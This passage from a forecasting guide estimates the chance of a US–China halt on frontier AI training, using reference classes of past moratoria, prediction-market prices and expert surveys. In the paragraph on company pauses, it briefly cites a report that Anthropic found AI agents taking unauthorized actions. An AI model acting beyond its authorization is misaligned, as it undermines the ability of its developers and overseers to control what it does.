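A forecaster who relies on the short moratoria gets a hazard rate of 15 percent a year. Converting the weapons record into a hazard rate requires assuming a time period, because Scharre and Lamberth's 61 percent doesn't refer to a fixed one. The table uses 1.6 percent a year, which assumes that 61 percent is the survival rate over thirty years. If it is the survival rate over five years, the hazard rate is 10 percent a year.

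The last two rows also require that nobody matches the capability of a forbidden model by a permitted route. They use an illustrative 40 percent chance that nobody does so over ten years, which corresponds to 63 percent over five years if the yearly risk is constant.

| What has to happen | Class used for duration | Adopted | Adopted and lasts 5 more years | 10 more years | 50 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
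| At least one government halts large runs | Short moratoria | 20% | 9% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| At least one government halts large runs | Weapons agreements | 20% | 18% | 17% | 9% |
| Both governments halt large runs | Short moratoria | 10% | 5% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Both governments halt large runs | Weapons agreements | 10% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Both do, and nobody reaches the capability | Short moratoria | 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
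| Both do, and nobody reaches the capability | Weapons agreements | 10% | 6% | 3% | under 0.1% |

For pauses of five or ten years, the forecast depends most on granularity, or how strictly a pause is described. Going from the loosest description to the strictest changes the forecast by a factor of about three over five years and about five over ten years. Changing the reference class changes it by a factor of about two over five years and about four over ten years. A still looser description would have a much larger effect, because if a pause by one company counts, the answer to the first question is already yes.

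The choice of class can matter far more over fifty years, because a small difference in the hazard rate adds up. The fifty-year figures from the weapons record also assume a constant hazard rate, which is hard to believe if training keeps getting cheaper.

Forecasters cannot estimate the chance of adoption from any class of past bans. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent quadruples every figure for a halt by both governments. A forecaster with limited time should therefore define the pause precisely, then study the two governments, and only then refine the hazard rate.

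### Published forecasts

Of the forecasts that platforms and expert panels published in 2026, the closest to the first question is on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In June, 144 forecasters put the chance of "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029" at 9 percent. Such an agreement could limit development without halting it, so it should be easier to achieve than the halt in the example.

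Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a stricter question with a later deadline. In March, traders in *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23 percent. The rules require a binding restriction with real enforcement, such as inspections or controls on chips. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing it against countries that refuse. But the rules set no minimum length, so a moratorium that collapsed after a month would still count.

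If the yearly chance of an agreement is constant, both forecasts imply between 3 and 4 percent a year, or about 13 to 14 percent from early December 2026 to the end of 2030. This is within the example's illustrative range of 5 to 20 percent. With the 15 percent hazard rate from the short moratoria, it gives about a 6 percent chance that governments adopt a halt and it lasts another five years. The close match between the two sites is partly luck, since their questions differ and very few people had traded on Manifold's.

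In March, another Manifold market, *AI Singularity (props)*, put the chance at 6 percent that the United States and China would sign an agreement "restricting frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks" before 2027. That implies almost 8 percent a year, more than twice the rate in the market on a moratorium. The agreement would be easier to reach than a moratorium, which may explain some of the gap. But such prices can be unreliable, since both markets were so small that one trader could have moved either price.

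In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict "the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds" by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2030 and a 75 percent chance by 2034. These probabilities are much higher than the forecast for a pause, but such a restriction is a much smaller step, since one government blocking one release would be enough and developers could go on training.

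Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided this did not count because the models had already been released. Someone who remembered only that "experts gave even odds of a government restriction" might have thought the forecast had come true within a week.

Panel experts who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint by companies substitutes for government action. If the second group is right, the company pauses of 2026 could make a government halt less likely.

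A low probability for a company pause can quickly become out of date. In June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed a 13 percent chance of such a pause before 2027. The rules count a pause in "any AI research training or development" by xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. On 1 September, International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations, and that OpenAI had paused work in August over cybersecurity risks. On a plain reading of the rules, either pause would count.

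On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the odds on another betting site. Anthropic had already paused some of its training the month before, so the 40 percent can't be interpreted without knowing how much training the company had to stop for it to count as a pause.

Older forecasts show that people can disagree even when the wording is the same. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) concerned a pause before 2026 in all training runs above a certain size. In June 2025 the forecast was 2.5 percent. A month earlier, traders in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* had put the probability at 12 percent, although their market was set to resolve the same way as the Metaculus question. By October 2025 the Metaculus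 forecast had fallen to 0.1 percent. An earlier version of the question, by the users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), had resolved No for all three companies.

Small changes in a question's wording may also affect the forecast. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) had a forecast of 19 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Six months earlier, the forecasts had been 35 and 71 percent for Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which required only that both countries sign. A country can sign a treaty without ratifying it, which would explain why the forecasts for signing were higher. But the two sets of forecasts were made six months apart, and only 19 people had answered the question about signing, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Both questions would count a treaty that only monitors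 AI, so none of these figures is a forecast of a pause.

### The fifty-year question

A halt that starts by 2030 can add very little to the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by the end of 2076. Even with a 20 percent chance of adoption and a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year, the chance that the halt is adopted and lasts fifty years is only 1.6 percent. Superintelligence could still fail to arrive because it is harder to build than expected or because a catastrophe ends AI research. A later agreement could also replace a failed halt, much as the 1963 treaty followed the collapse of the nuclear test moratorium.

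A forecaster might put the combined chance of these other routes anywhere from 5 to 30 percent, again as an illustration. That uncertainty is many times larger than the halt's contribution, so someone who uses the fifty-year question to judge a proposed pause is mostly forecasting the other routes.

A pause can also achieve its aim without changing the fifty-year answer. If a five-year pause delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2040, safety researchers would gain the time that supporters of the pause wanted, but the answer to the third question would still be No.

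Forecasters have little experience with such long periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analysed predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that expertise can help over decades on some subjects. Even this unusually long study covers only half of the fifty-year window, and its subjects change much more slowly than AI.

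### Reporting the result

A useful report names the class, gives a range and states what would change the forecast. With the illustrative inputs, it might read:

As of 5 December 2026, we estimate a 10 percent chance (range 5 to 20) that the United States and China will both halt training runs above the stated limit for at least six months, starting by the end of 2030. If they do, we estimate a 47 percent chance (range 37 to 78) that the halt will last another five years, based on three short research and weapons moratoria. The chance of both is about 5 percent (range 2 to 16). If the two countries agreed to inspect each other's data centres, we would raise our estimate for the initial halt to 30 percent and the combined estimate to 14 percent. If someone matched the best models of 2026 with a tenth of the chips, we would raise our estimate of the yearly chance that the halt ends to 30 percent,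 and the combined estimate would fall to 2 percent.

Laying out the forecast this way lets readers see which estimate to dispute. A reader who thinks the governments are more willing to stop can change the 10 percent and keep the rest, while one who rejects the three moratoria as precedents can use another reference class. The forecaster should also record the exact wording of the questions and the reason for choosing the class, so that readers can tell whether a later revision reflects new evidence or a new definition.

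The table lists errors that forecasters and their readers can check for.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using the success rate of past bans as the chance of a new one | The forecast is near 60 percent and has no separate figure for adoption |
| Treating a low chance of adoption as proof that a pause would fail | The writer says "impossible" but discusses only whether governments want a pause |
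| Counting a company's pause as a pause by governments | The evidence concerns OpenAI or Anthropic, but the conclusion concerns countries |
| Ignoring falling costs | The ten-year chance is almost as high as the five-year chance, with no explanation |
| Leaving out restraints that still hold | Every past case in the class has an end date |
| Choosing the class after seeing the outcomes | The class is small, its success rate is extreme, and nobody wrote down the rules for inclusion |
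| Quoting a market without its rules | The percentage appears without exact wording or a date |
| Hiding invented inputs | The result has a decimal place, but the adoption chance has no source and no label |
| Judging a probability by one outcome | The writer calls a 13 percent forecast wrong because the event happened |

The last error is the easiest to make with AI pauses, because there have been so few. Events with a 13 percent chance should happen about one time in eight, so the company pauses of 2026 don't prove that the June forecast was careless. Forecasters can check their calibration only by recording many forecasts and seeing whether events they gave a 10 percent chance happen about a tenth of the time. Those who want that feedback before 2030 could add questions with earlier dates, such as whether the two governments will agree by the end of 2027 on how to inspect data centres.
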